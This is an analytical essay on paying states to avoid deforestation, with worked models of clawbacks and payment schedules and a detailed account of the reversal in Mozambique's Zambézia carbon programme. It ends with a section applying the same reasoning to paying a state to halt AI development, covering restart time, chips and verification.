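Suppose a state has received $200 million, which it must repay if it clears the forest, and could earn $150 million from logging. If repayment were certain, the state would lose $50 million by clearing. If the donor has only a 50% chance of collecting, the expected repayment is $100 million and the state can expect to gain $50 million by clearing. The repayment requirement deters the state only if the chance of collection is above 75%.

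Delay has a similar effect. A state that discounts the future at 5% a year would regard repaying $200 million without interest in ten years as a cost of about $123 million today. Clearing would then be profitable even if repayment were certain.

The donor could demand more than it paid. With a 50% chance of collecting, it would have to claim over $300 million to deter the state, but a larger claim is harder to collect from a poor country. Collateral works better because it raises the chance of collection. If $100 million of the payment sat in an account abroad that the donor could seize, the state would expect to lose that sum plus half of the other $100 million, which equals what it could earn from logging. Any larger deposit would make clearing unprofitable. But the state cannot spend money it has pledged, so a large deposit is much like withholding later instalments.

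States repay most of their debts, including those no court could enforce, largely because they want to borrow again. A clawback may work for the same reason if the donor is also a major lender or has more money to offer. When Mozambique's Zambézia programme suffered its reversal, the parties were still working together, and they changed the contract.

### Ecuador's Yasuní certificates

Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground included a clawback. In 2007 President Rafael Correa proposed not to drill the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini fields, which lie partly under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return, he asked other countries and private donors for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The UN Development Programme agreed in 2010 to administer the fund.

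Contributors were to receive Yasuní Guarantee Certificates for the amount they had paid. The certificates earned no interest and had no maturity date. They became repayable only if Ecuador began to extract the oil.

Even if Ecuador had kept that promise in full, the certificates would have been a weak deterrent. If the oil was worth $7.2 billion and donors had paid the whole $3.6 billion, Ecuador could have drilled, refunded the donors and still had $7.2 billion, twice what it would have kept by leaving the oil alone. Any rise in the oil price would have widened the gap, because the refund was fixed. A donor repaid after 20 years would also have lost about 45% of the money's value at a 3% discount rate.

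The fund was to invest its capital in renewable energy within Ecuador. This would have reduced the country's need for oil revenue, but much of the money would have been tied up in power plants when the certificates fell due, so the treasury would have had to pay them from other sources.

None of this was tested on a large scale. When Correa ended the scheme in August 2013, blaming the international community for failing to contribute, donors had paid in about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target. Refunding it all would have cost Ecuador very little compared with the oil's value, so the certificates gave it almost no reason not to drill.

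Production began in 2016. In an August 2023 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to stop drilling in the fields, with no foreign payment on offer. By then Ecuador had wells, pipelines and revenue to give up, so halting extraction cost more than leaving the fields untouched would have.

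## Spreading payments over time

A donor that doubts it could recover its money can spread its payments over time instead. If donors had paid Ecuador a yearly sum for as long as it left the Yasuní oil in the ground, Ecuador would have lost the remaining payments when it started to drill, and nobody would have needed to demand a refund.

A payer can pay a lump sum at the start, pay each year for avoided clearing, or pay an annual rent for each hectare of forest still standing. It can also put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it only if the forest remains. These arrangements differ in how much money the recipient still has to lose at any given time.

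### The smallest payment that works

In a simplified example, a landowner can clear a hectare of forest for a one-off gain of G, which includes the timber and the value of the farmland. The payer checks the forest once a year and pays p if it is still standing. The owner can clear only just before each check, and values a dollar received next year at δ dollars today, where δ is less than one. Payments have no end date, and G and p stay constant.

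An owner who never clears receives p now and every year afterwards, which is worth

p + δp + δ²p + … = p/(1 − δ).

An owner who clears receives G and no further payments. Keeping the forest is at least as good if p/(1 − δ) ≥ G, so the payment must satisfy

p ≥ (1 − δ)G.

With G at $1,000 and δ at 1/1.1, p must be at least $91 a hectare, because $1,000 received next year is worth only $909 today. Each payment buys one year's delay, so an owner who has received $91 a year for decades can still clear the hectare for $1,000 when the payments stop.

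If the payer takes L years to notice the clearing, the owner collects G and L more payments. Only the payments after that are at risk, and they are worth δ^L × p/(1 − δ) today. The condition becomes

p ≥ (1 − δ)G/δ^L.

| Years of payments after clearing (L) | Smallest yearly payment per hectare |
|---|---|
| 0 | $91 |
| 1 | $100 |
| 2 | $110 |
| 5 | $146 |
| 10 | $236 |

If an owner can take a payment and fell the trees the next day, they keep one payment, so the minimum is $100. The lag could also be five years, because the Article 6.4 rules let some projects leave five years between monitoring reports once they stop earning credits.

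A lag causes more trouble if the contract has a fixed end. With a five-year lag, no yearly payment, however large, can deter clearing in the last five years, because the owner can clear and still collect everything that remains. The payer would have to hold back a final sum of at least $611 a hectare, which is what $1,000 earns in five years at 10%, until an inspection at the end.

If beef prices rise enough to double G, the minimum doubles too, to $182 a year.

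### What each schedule leaves to lose

Suppose a payer wants the same hectare to stand for 20 years and notices any clearing at once. The owner can still clear it when the 20 years end, so the payments have to make waiting until then as attractive as clearing now. To do that, they must be worth $851 to the owner today. The table shows what the remaining payments are worth to the owner at each date.

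| Schedule | Start | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $851 immediately, once the owner has it | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $91 a year for 20 years | $851 | $614 | $91 | $0 |
| $91 a year with no end date | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,727 from escrow after 20 years | $851 | $2,208 | $5,207 | $0 |

An owner paid in a lump sum loses nothing by clearing the forest the next day unless the payer can enforce a clawback. With yearly payments, the owner always has just enough left to receive to offset the gain from clearing early. By year 19 only $91 remains to be paid, but that equals what the owner would gain by clearing then instead of waiting for the contract to end.

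Under the escrow payment, the owner has more to lose as time passes, which protects against a rise in G. But it is expensive if the payer is more patient than the owner. A donor whose investments earn 4% would need to set aside about $2,610 today to fund the final payment, compared with about $1,280 for the 20 yearly ones. An owner who receives nothing for 20 years may also be unable to pay for guards or firebreaks. Combining yearly payments with a smaller final one would reduce both problems.

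An endowment can fund a rent with no end date. The payer puts capital into a fund, and the owner receives the income only while the forest stands. At a 4% return, paying $91 a hectare every year forever takes about $2,360 of capital per hectare, but an owner who discounts the future at 10% values that income at only $1,000. If the forest falls, the trustees can return the capital or use it to protect another forest. Escrow and endowments reassure the owner that the money exists, but someone independent of both sides must decide whether the forest is standing.

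### Paying for results or for hectares

Yearly payments also differ in what they reward. Norway's agreement with Guyana paid for results. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) reports that Guyana received $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it saved against its reference level, with each hectare counted as 100 tonnes. Guyana therefore lost $500 for each extra hectare it cleared, as long as its deforestation stayed below the reference level.

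Ecuador's Socio Bosque programme pays forest owners a yearly rent of $60 for each of the first 20 hectares and $30 for each hectare between 20 and 50, according to Initiative 20x20's *Ecuador's Socio Bosque Program*. If the lower rate applies only to the hectares above 20, an owner with 50 hectares receives $2,100 a year.

Results payments are much cheaper, but they give a government less to lose if it decides to open a whole forest to clearing. Suppose a country has a million hectares of forest, a reference level of 5,000 hectares cleared a year, and earnings of $1,000 from each hectare cleared. A donor paying $1,000 for each hectare of avoided clearing would spend at most $5 million a year, which would be enough to discourage clearing one more hectare. But at a 10% discount rate, all the future payments are worth only $55 million to the government. Clearing the whole forest would earn $1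 billion, so the government would gain even if it could clear only a tenth of it before the donor stopped paying.

A rent of $91 on every hectare would put the full $1 billion at stake, but it would cost $91 million a year, most of it for forest that nobody was about to clear.

The penalty for a small breach matters too. If an Ecuadorian owner with 50 hectares lost only the $30 rent on the hectare they cleared, clearing it would be profitable only if they gained more than $330. If they lost the entire $2,100, clearing the first hectare would be far more costly, but once they had done so, there would be no payments left to deter them from clearing the other 49.

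### Whether the payer will keep paying

Recipients also have to judge the payer. Let s be the chance each year that the payments continue for another year. If the payer detects clearing immediately, s makes no difference to the minimum payment, because the owner can collect this year's money and clear if next year's does not arrive. With a detection lag, keeping the forest today earns a payment only L years from now, and the condition becomes

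p ≥ (1 − δ)G/(δs)^L.

With a five-year lag and a 90% chance of renewal each year, there is a 59% chance that the payer will still be there when that payment is due, so the minimum rises from $146 to $248 a hectare. A payer with an uncertain budget therefore has a strong reason to check forests often and pay promptly.

Budgets for these payments can shrink quickly. Mexico's fell from over $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017, as part of government-wide cuts, according to the World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018). The area Mexico enrolled or renewed each year fell from almost 600,000 hectares to less than 170,000.

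Recipients may also retaliate if they are not paid in full. Harstad cites a press report about villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

Costa Rica gave its forest payments a dedicated source of income, a tax on fossil fuels. The programme has paid out $565 million in total, according to *Payment for Ecosystem Services in Costa Rica*. The 1996 law that created the payments also banned the clearing of mature forest. A ban reduces what an owner can expect to gain from clearing, so a smaller payment may be enough to prevent it. But the ban also makes it hard to tell how much of the country's forest recovery the payments caused.

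### Why a willing payer may wait

Even a payer with plenty of money may put off paying. Unlike a car buyer, someone who wants a distant forest to survive already has what they want while it stands. Harstad calls such a forest a conservation good. The buyer needs to pay only if the owner would otherwise clear the forest, and the owner has a reason to keep it if the buyer is likely to pay soon.

Harstad's model has one buyer and one owner. Each year the buyer decides whether to buy the forest, and if it does not, the owner decides whether to clear it. Both know what the forest is worth to the other, and the buyer can stay away from negotiations. The price is higher than what the owner would gain from clearing the forest and lower than what the buyer would lose.

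If the buyer were certain to buy next year, the owner would wait rather than clear, so the buyer would have no reason to buy now. If the owner were certain to clear, the buyer would pay immediately, but then the owner would rather wait for the money than clear. So unless the price is close to what the owner could earn by clearing, each side acts at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

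Suppose clearing would earn the owner $1,000, losing the forest would cost the buyer $3,000, and the price is $2,000. With δ at 1/1.1, let b be the yearly chance that the buyer buys. The owner is indifferent between clearing now and waiting a year if

1,000 = δ × [2,000b + 1,000(1 − b)],

which gives b = 10%. Let c be the chance that the owner clears in a year when the buyer stays away. The buyer is indifferent between paying now and waiting if

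2,000 = 3,000c + δ × 2,000(1 − c),

which gives c = 15%. The buyer eventually saves the forest with a probability of only 42%, even though a sale at any price between $1,000 and $3,000 would leave both sides better off. For a forest that the owner can clear piece by piece, Harstad reads the probabilities as shares of the remaining forest bought and cleared each year.

A threat to clear therefore brings in money, but raising the price can backfire. At $2,500, the buyer's yearly chance of buying falls to 7% and the owner's chance of clearing rises to 31%, so the forest has only a 19% chance of being saved.

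The owner does better by making the threat to clear more credible. If a new logging road raises the gain from clearing to $1,500, the buyer's yearly chance of buying at $2,000 rises from 10% to 30%. The road adds $550 to the owner's expected payoff at the start, but only $500 to the value of clearing. An owner might therefore build a road even if logging would never cover its cost. By the same logic, the owner gains nothing from making the forest more valuable to the buyer.

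Renting has similar problems, because a buyer who expects the owner to wait can skip a year's payment. The lowest rent that works in Harstad's model is the $91 derived above. At rents between $91 and $100, an owner who isn't paid this year would rather clear the forest than wait for next year's rent, so the buyer always pays and the forest stands. Above $100, the owner is willing to wait, which tempts the buyer to skip payments. Higher rents can make the forest less safe, although a buyer could hardly aim for such a narrow range without knowing exactly what clearing was worth.

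Renting leaves the owner responsible for protecting the forest, whereas a foreign buyer might struggle to keep out illegal loggers or prevent a government from taking the land back. In the published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), Harstad concludes that renting is better than buying only if both the gain from clearing and the buyer's cost of protection are large. This would explain why conservation groups buy land at home while governments pay other countries year by year.

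The result depends heavily on what the two sides can commit to. If the buyer could not avoid negotiating, the two sides would agree at once. The owner could also set a deadline and clear the forest if the buyer missed it, and a buyer who believed this threat would pay immediately. Harstad sets such outcomes aside because both sides would prefer to agree on a new deadline once the old one had passed. That objection is reasonable for a one-time threat, but an owner with many forests might carry out the threat to make later ones believable. Escrow would prevent the buyer from skipping payments after signing the deal, but not from delaying the signing.

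### Forests after payments stop

If a payment only delays clearing, clearing should resume when the payment ends. The strongest evidence on how fast it resumes comes from western Uganda. For two years, from 2011 to 2013, a conservation charity there offered forest owners about $28 a hectare, paid at the end of each year, to stop clearing. Researchers chose at random which 60 of 121 villages would receive the offer, and Jayachandran and colleagues reported the first results in *Cash for carbon* (2017).

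The World Bank's study used satellite images from December 2016, three years after the payments stopped, to see what had happened since.

| Loss of tree cover since 2011 | Villages with the offer | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| After about 1.5 years | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| After about 5.5 years | 37.4% | 46.6% |

Between those dates, the World Bank puts the yearly loss at 7.4% in villages that had received the offer and 8.3% in the others. Compounding the cumulative figures in the table gives higher rates, about 10% and 12%. By either calculation, clearing in the villages with the offer resumed at close to the rate in the others, but their total losses did not catch up. The gap in tree cover grew from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that it stayed the same. The second period includes about half a year when owners were still under contract, so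 the rate of loss in the villages with the offer may have been slightly higher once payments ended.

The World Bank estimated that the programme's climate benefits were worth almost 15 times its costs if the delay in clearing lasted, 2.4 times if owners caught up on clearing within four years, and less than the costs if they caught up immediately.

*Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (Kemigisha, Babweteera and colleagues, 2023) followed 268 recipients and non-recipients of payments from the same programme. Four years after the programme ended, the study no longer detected any effect on the rate of clearing, but the forest saved earlier was still there. The gains were less likely to last where owners had little farmland or lived far from agricultural markets.

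Payments might make people less willing to protect forest for free. Vorlaufer et al. (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, tested this in Uganda six years after the last payment by asking people to choose between tree seedlings that differed in how much they benefit the environment. They found no such effect, but choosing a seedling is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up farmland.

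A project along Brazil's Transamazon highway is often cited as a second case in which clearing resumed but did not cancel out the forest saved earlier. It offered small farmers up to $725 a year to keep forest on their land and avoid using fire, until Brazil's Amazon Fund declined to renew its funding in 2017. In *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ initiative (Pará, Brazil)*, Carrilho, Demarchi and colleagues (2022) used interviews from 2010, 2014 and 2019 to compare 52 participating households with similar households from a group of 46 elsewhere. By 2014, participants had kept forest on an extra 8% to 10% of their land, or 6 to 8 hectares per farm. From 2014 to 2019, the two groups' rates of forest loss did not differ significantly.

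This evidence about what happens after payments end is weaker than it first appears. The farmers had signed contracts by the 2014 interviews but received their first payment soon afterwards, so they saved forest in the first period in anticipation of the money. The second period combines more than three years of payments with about two years without them. Participants might have kept saving forest until 2017 and then cleared faster, or the payments might have stopped working earlier.

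The sample is also too small to rule out catching up. In one estimate, participants' advantage shrank by 1.75 percentage points after 2014, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the full 7.8-point gain could have disappeared.

Carrilho and colleagues also summarise two studies of national programmes. Guyana lost 35% less tree cover between 2010 and 2015 than researchers estimated it would have without Norway's money, and losses rose after payments stopped. The rise alone does not show whether later losses cancelled out the earlier reduction. In Ecuador, Socio Bosque suspended payments to some owners between 2015 and 2017. Most continued to clear less than similar owners outside the programme, but those near roads or oil wells went back to clearing at about the same rate as non-participants. This fits the compliance condition, since clearing is probably worth more where owners can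 get goods to market.

In *Impermanence and failure* (2022), Erbaugh found that among Sumatran villages that had received conservation payments, the highest-paid lost the most forest between 2000 and 2016. He got the same result from four different analyses, according to Mongabay's *A conservation failure in Sumatra serves a cautionary tale for PES schemes* (2022). In a survey covering 51 villages, households in the scheme were more likely to grow coffee and cinnamon than those in similar villages outside it. The payments may have helped them plant these crops, but the survey does not prove it.

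In *What happens after conservation payments stop?*, Carrilho and Wunder (2023) treat Sumatra as a case where payments left the forest worse off in the long run. They suggest this can happen when recipients spend the money on chainsaws or pasture. They expect it to be rare, but few studies have followed forests after payments stopped, so nobody knows how often it happens.

Changes tend to last longer when a payment helps people start something that later pays for itself. In Colombia, farmers paid to plant trees on their pastures had mostly kept the trees four years after the payments ended. Rasch, Wünscher and colleagues returned to a sister project in Costa Rica after a decade (*Permanence of PES and the role of social context*, 2021), and Carrilho and colleagues describe the changes there as largely permanent too. These farmers could profit from the trees, unlike most people paid to leave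 a forest alone. The Transamazon project also offered free supplies and technical advice to help participants earn a living in other ways, but about half of those interviewed in 2019 had not taken up any of these alternatives.

Where no such alternative exists, the payer must keep renewing the contracts. *Sustained participation in a Payments for Ecosystem Services program reduces deforestation* covers three municipalities in Chiapas, Mexico, where owners could sign consecutive five-year contracts. Payments reduced clearing after one contract and after two, and longer enrolment had a larger effect, but only on land at higher risk of clearing. A payer with a limited budget should therefore renew contracts on high-risk land first. These may also be the most expensive to renew, because the owners have the most to gain from clearing.

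## Responding to a reversal in Mozambique's Zambézia programme

In January 2019 the World Bank agreed to buy forest credits from Zambézia, a province in central Mozambique. According to FCPF's *Mozambique Country Profile* (2024), the Bank would pay up to $50 million for 10 million tonnes. It bought only 1,769,807 credits at $5 each, or about $8.8 million, because clearing in 2021 and 2022 cancelled everything the programme had saved.

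The programme covers 5.3 million hectares. A 2018 decree gives the state ownership of every credit from Mozambique's forests, so the government was the seller. Separate World Bank projects paid for land titles, tree planting and better farming methods.

### The size of the loss

Mozambique's final figures are in FCPF's *ER Monitoring Report* (2025). The totals differ by a tonne or so because of rounding.

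| Period | Reference level (t) | Emissions (t) | Saved (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 15,759,804 | 11,613,545 | 4,146,258 |
| 2021 | 5,253,267 | 11,325,034 | −6,071,767 |
| 2022 | 5,253,267 | 6,645,702 | −1,392,435 |
| All five years | 26,266,338 | 29,584,281 | −3,317,943 |

Emissions in 2021 alone were enough to cancel the earlier saving. Over both years the province emitted 7,464,202 tonnes more than the reference level, but only the 4.1 million tonnes it had previously saved could count as a reversal. FCPF treats the other 3.3 million as non-performance, so Mozambique earns nothing for those years but owes no credits for that part of the excess.

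The audit firm Aster Global checked the calculation and put the margin of error at 40% (*Verification Report*, 2026). Even if the true excess were 40% smaller, it would be about 4.5 million tonnes, still more than the whole earlier saving.

FCPF had divided the credits from 2018 to 2020 as follows.

| Use | Credits |
|---|---|
| Available to sell | 2,524,661 |
| Buffer pool | 1,359,433 |
| Held back for uncertainty | 262,163 |
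| Total | 4,146,257 |

FAO's account of the same reversal gives about 3.8 million credits issued and 1.3 million held in reserve. The 3.8 million figure probably excludes the credits held back for uncertainty and is rounded down, since the other two rows add up to 3,884,094.

### Whose credits cover the loss

Mozambique had set aside 35% of its credits for reversals, enough to cover only about a third of a total loss. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility takes the rest from other sources, in an order fixed by its June 2024 rules. The table applies those rules to Mozambique.

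| Source, in order | Credits used | Still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique's deposits in the pool | 1,359,433 | 2,786,824 |
| Its credits held back for uncertainty | 262,163 | 2,524,661 |
| Any excess credits it still holds | up to 754,854 | 1,769,807 |
| Other countries' deposits | 1,769,807 | 0 |

The third row assumes that Mozambique kept all the sellable credits that the World Bank did not buy. Other countries would then cover exactly the number the World Bank bought. If Mozambique no longer holds any of the credits the World Bank did not buy, other countries would have to cover 2,524,661.

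The pool appears large enough to cover either figure. In 2024 the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility estimated the effect under its older system, in which each country kept most of its deposits in its own reserve and put credits equal to 5% of its results in a shared pool. Mozambique's reserve held 1,165,228 credits, leaving 2,981,030 for the shared pool to cover. That would have cut the shared pool by 57%, from 5,223,737 credits to 2,242,706, too few to cover a second loss of the same size.

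FCPF then merged the separate reserves into the shared pool. FCPF (2024) made the new rules mandatory that July, while Mozambique's case was still open. FCPF estimated that the reversal would use up 23% of the merged pool. The merger let one country's loss draw on reserves that other countries had kept for themselves, but it added no credits. FCPF consulted all 15 of its programmes and reported that none had expressed concern.

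The other countries share the loss in proportion to their deposits, so they have fewer reserve credits to take with them when they move to ART's pool, unless Mozambique replaces the credits it used.

It is less clear whether FCPF has cancelled the credits. Aster Global concluded in January 2026 that 4,146,257 credits "need to be cancelled", which does not establish that they have been. Mozambique's monitoring report counts all of them against the buffer pool, but the June 2024 rules would take some from the credits held back for uncertainty and from any excess credits.

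There is also some doubt about which version of the rules applies. *Addressing potential reversals from Mozambique’s ER Program* (FCPF, 2023) commits FCPF to following the latest version available when verification ended. Aster Global worked from version 4.2.1, dated March 2025. If version 4.3 was available by January 2026, FCPF would have to use that version.

### Four years from loss to verification

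| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | FCPF announces the first verified savings |
| 2021–2022 | Clearing cancels the programme's savings |
| 30 November 2023 | Mozambique reports the loss |
| 3 July 2024 | Aster Global begins its verification |
| 31 December 2024 | The crediting period ends |
| 30 June–1 July 2025 | The World Bank and Mozambique sign the contract cut |
| 27 January 2026 | Aster Global confirms the loss |

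FCPF (2021) announced 2,040,904 tonnes of verified emission reductions halfway through the year in which clearing reversed all of them. The World Bank paid $6.4 million for the first 1.28 million tonnes after auditors finished checking them that May. The audit could confirm only that the forest had stood until the end of 2018, not that it was still standing when the payment arrived.

The delay came mainly from reporting and auditing, not from satellite monitoring. Mozambique's monitoring unit had a tool for detecting clearing nationwide each year, but the programme reported on 2021 and 2022 together and filed its report 11 months after the second year ended. FCPF then took seven months to start the audit, which took almost 19 months.

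Aster Global raised 32 major requests for correction, some about image dates and mislabelled forest types. In one round, Mozambique replied in February 2025 and Aster Global did not send its next findings until July. After this review, the excess differed by two tonnes from the figure Mozambique had reported in 2023.

Combining years may also have hidden an earlier warning sign. *Crooked Carbon Business*, reddmonitor's critical account of the programme, reports that emissions were already above the baseline in 2020. The FCPF counted 2019 and 2020 together, so low emissions in 2019 could offset the excess in 2020.

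The delay would have cost more if the World Bank had paid in advance. Because it paid only for verified results, it never bought credits for 2021 or 2022. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a four-year lag in stopping payments would make the smallest payment that deters clearing 46% larger.

### Why clearing rose

Mozambique attributes most of the clearing to shifting cultivation, in which small farmers cut forest for new fields and move on when the soil is exhausted. A study in the programme area found that it caused more than 80% of deforestation. But small-scale farming was already the main cause before 2021, so it does not by itself explain why emissions nearly tripled from their average over the previous three years.

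A more specific explanation is that farmers were growing more pigeon peas, which local traders export to Asia. Another is the pandemic, which may have pushed people who had lost work in towns back into farming and made forests harder to supervise. Mozambique's report presents this as speculation. Its field evidence comes from interviews near the city of Mocuba, where at least one farmer had opened new land after losing income in the city.

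Aster Global described the pandemic as a likely cause, but its staff did not visit Mozambique. They relied on video calls and documents, including an unfinished study of why clearing had increased. Their check of the satellite data is much stronger evidence of how much forest was lost than of why people cleared it.

The programme's activities were also small compared with the area it aimed to protect. By 2020, farmers had planted 931 hectares of agroforestry, a mix of trees and crops. This exceeded the planned 750 hectares but covered less than 0.02% of the programme area. The projects also confirmed land rights for 37,671 farmers on about 60,600 hectares. Such work may help in the long run, but meeting these targets did not prevent a large rise in clearing across the rest of the area.

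This kind of loss is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. Thousands of farmers chose to clear land, but the government that sold the credits may not have been able to stop them. FCPF's cancellation rules allow the pool to cover such losses but require the country to repay the credits, so that it still has a reason to prevent clearing.

### What Mozambique kept, lost and owed

Mozambique seems to have kept all the money it had already been paid. The World Bank's *Amendment N.2 to the Carbon Fund of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility* (2025) cut the contract to the 1,769,807 credits already bought and set the minimum delivery for 2021 and 2022 at zero. It contains no demand for repayment. Mozambique lost the chance to earn the remaining $41 million.

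The World Bank and Mozambique made this change almost seven months before Aster Global finished its work. They could agree to stop future purchases without settling the exact size of the loss, but cancelling credits and collecting a debt required a verified number.

Under the June 2024 rules, a country must replace the buffer credits that FCPF cancels because of its reversal. If all 4,146,257 credits came from the buffers, replacing them at the contract price would cost $20.7 million, more than twice what Mozambique had received. The debt is larger than the payment because it also covers credits that the World Bank never bought. But FCPF expects countries to repay with credits from later emission reductions, so Mozambique would not have to buy replacements at that price.

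A country with a small, early loss can start selling up to 30% of its new credits once it has repaid half the debt. But if the loss comes in the third year of the crediting period or later, or exceeds half of the country's deposits in the pool, the country cannot sell any until it has repaid in full. Mozambique's loss met both conditions.

It also had to make up the loss by the end of the crediting period. With only 2023 and 2024 left, it would have needed to save about 2.07 million tonnes a year, which meant cutting annual emissions to about 3.2 million tonnes, less than half their 2022 level. The deadline passed 13 months before Aster Global confirmed the loss.

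The debt also weakened Mozambique's incentive to protect the forest. Even if the country had cut emissions that far, it could not have sold any of the new credits until it had repaid the pool. A government deciding whether to spend scarce money on forest guards in 2023 could therefore expect no carbon revenue from two very successful years. The revised contract removed any remaining prospect of further sales, because its schedule ends in 2022.

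If a country still owes credits when its payment agreement ends, FCPF cancels any excess credits the country holds, up to the number it owes. The buffer rules do not provide for a cash penalty or require the country to buy credits elsewhere. If Mozambique has no excess credits left, it may never replace the credits it owes, and other countries' deposits will have covered the loss.

### What the critics and the World Bank concluded

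Simon Counsell and Jutta Kill, whom reddmonitor quotes, argued that the reversal seemed to have wiped out the programme's own buffer. This is true of Mozambique's deposits but not of the shared pool. They also complained that FCPF had not calculated how many credits the buffer held after the 2019–2020 period. The final monitoring report gives a figure, but FCPF published it long after outsiders most needed it to judge the risk.

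The critics conclude more broadly that the programme failed to stop deforestation. The programme's own accounts support this, since emissions over the five years were 13% above the reference level. reddmonitor also cites satellite data showing that Zambézia lost 398,000 hectares of forest from 2018 to 2023. That figure covers the whole province, only part of which is in the programme, and it does not show how much would have been lost without the payments.

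The reference level cannot settle that question either, because it stays at the average of past emissions even if a pandemic or demand for a new export crop raises clearing. Emissions in 2021 might have been higher still without the programme. But the savings before 2021 could equally have come from a lull in clearing that the programme did not cause.

The World Bank's facility drew narrower lessons about risk scores and pooling. In a webinar that September, FCPF (2024) told countries that some programmes had underestimated their reversal risk and that the facility would require better evidence for the scores. But better scoring could not have covered Mozambique's loss, because raising its set-aside from 35% to the 40% maximum would have added about 194,000 credits, less than 5% of the loss.

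After the total reversal, Aster Global again approved a set-aside of 35%. It gave the highest rating to every risk except the strength and coordination of Mozambique's institutions, which it rated as medium.

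## What a state paid to halt AI development could resume

Satellite images could show how much forest Zambézia had lost, but anyone who paid a state to halt AI development would first have to define what counts as a loss. Nobody has yet paid for such a halt, so this section relies mostly on reasoning, with some evidence from pauses at one AI company and from a freeze on North Korea's reactors.

### What would count as a reversal

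The payer buys delay, meaning time in which the state does not reach a capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. An AI reversal is a later event that cancels some or all of the delay already paid for. A contract could look for any of these:

- The state resumes a prohibited training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Inspectors may notice a large run in progress, but a developer could split it into smaller ones.
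- The state passes a limit on compute (the amount of computation used in training) or on capability. Inspectors can measure compute before a run finishes. A capability limit is closer to what the payer cares about, but testers can detect a breach only once the model exists.
- The state uses assets it kept to catch up with where it would have been. This measures the lost delay most directly, but it needs a baseline that nobody can observe, like a forest's reference level.

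Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training compute and points out that the cap would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A state could therefore never break the cap and still move closer to the prohibited capability. Similarly, FAO's hypothetical forest lost most of its savings after year 30, although the owner was clearing no faster than before.

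### Whether the delay survives

Restart time is how long a state needs to reach the prohibited capability after it decides to resume. It depends on the state's latent capability, which is the chips, trained models, data, methods and skilled people it still has.

Suppose a state would reach the capability in 30 months without a payment, but halts for the first 24. If R is its restart time when the halt ends, it gets there in month 24 + R, and

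delay left = 24 + R − 30.

| What happens after the halt | Restart time (months) | Capability reached in month | Delay left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state resumes at its old pace | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| It catches up partly | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| It catches up fully | 6 | 30 | 0 |

In the first row, the payer keeps the whole delay, as it does when a forest owner goes back to the old rate of clearing. In the last row, the payment has not delayed the prohibited capability at all, though the payer has had two years without the weaker systems the state would have built on the way.

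An AI halt can also weaken without any decision by the state, just as a forest can burn. Thieves could copy a stored model, or a developer abroad could publish one, and either event would shorten the time needed to restart development.

### What the state keeps

The entries on decay in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Asset | How fast it loses value | Whether inspectors can check it | What the parties can do with it |
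|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Over years, as newer chips overtake them | Large sites, yes; small clusters, with difficulty | Destroy them, hold them in custody or leave them idle |
| Model weights | Files do not wear out, but better models can overtake them | Only the copies they know about | Hold or delete known copies |
| Training data | Slowly, and developers can collect much of it again | Only the copies they know about | Hold or delete known copies |
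| Algorithms | They do not decay, and research may improve them | Barely | Restrict new research |
| Engineers | Skills fade over years and people move on | Partly, through employment records | Move them to other work |

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit on ordinary storage drives. A state can delete weights and data in front of inspectors, but it cannot prove that no other copies exist. Methods are even harder to remove, because they are in published papers and in people's heads.

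Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and large-scale computing requires many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would move the vast majority of AI chips to monitored sites. Inspectors could then see how owners use the chips, or confirm that they are switched off. According to the commentary, this is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace the monitored sites, but the commentary cites an estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones could be ready in months.

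A state that expels the inspectors can switch idle chips back on. If another country holds the chips, or the parties have destroyed them, the state must first obtain replacements. How long that takes depends on whether other countries will sell to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls appear hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. A state might ask to keep chips designed only for running finished models, but this may not be safe until engineers make such chips inefficient enough at training.

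Data centres take less time to replace. Finke cites one that a developer completed in about four months, and reports that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months. Demolishing a data centre might therefore delay a restart by a year or less if the state kept its chips.

A state can rebuild several things at once, so its restart time depends on whichever takes longest to replace. Suppose it would need 24 months to replace its chips, 12 to build a data centre and six to rehire its engineers, and then four months to train a model. Its restart time would be 16 months if it lost the data centre and the engineers, and 28 if it lost the chips, whether or not it lost the other two as well. A payer should therefore concentrate on whatever takes longest to replace, provided inspectors can check it, and that will usually be the chips.

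The payer wants a long restart time, but the recipient has a reason to refuse one, because it will want to restart quickly if a rival breaks the agreement or an outsider starts to catch up. Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could respond to an outsider that had begun building a large data centre. Finke also uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a state that took a year longer than its rival to restart could lose its lead.

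### Why restart time can shrink during a halt

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k each year, after t years a developer needs 1/k^t of the original amount.

Suppose that when a halt begins, reaching the prohibited capability would take 90,000 chips running for 100 days. The last column shows how many of the same chips would be needed two years later to reach it in the same time.

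| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after one year | Total fall after two years | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 | 9 | 10,000 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 100 | 900 |
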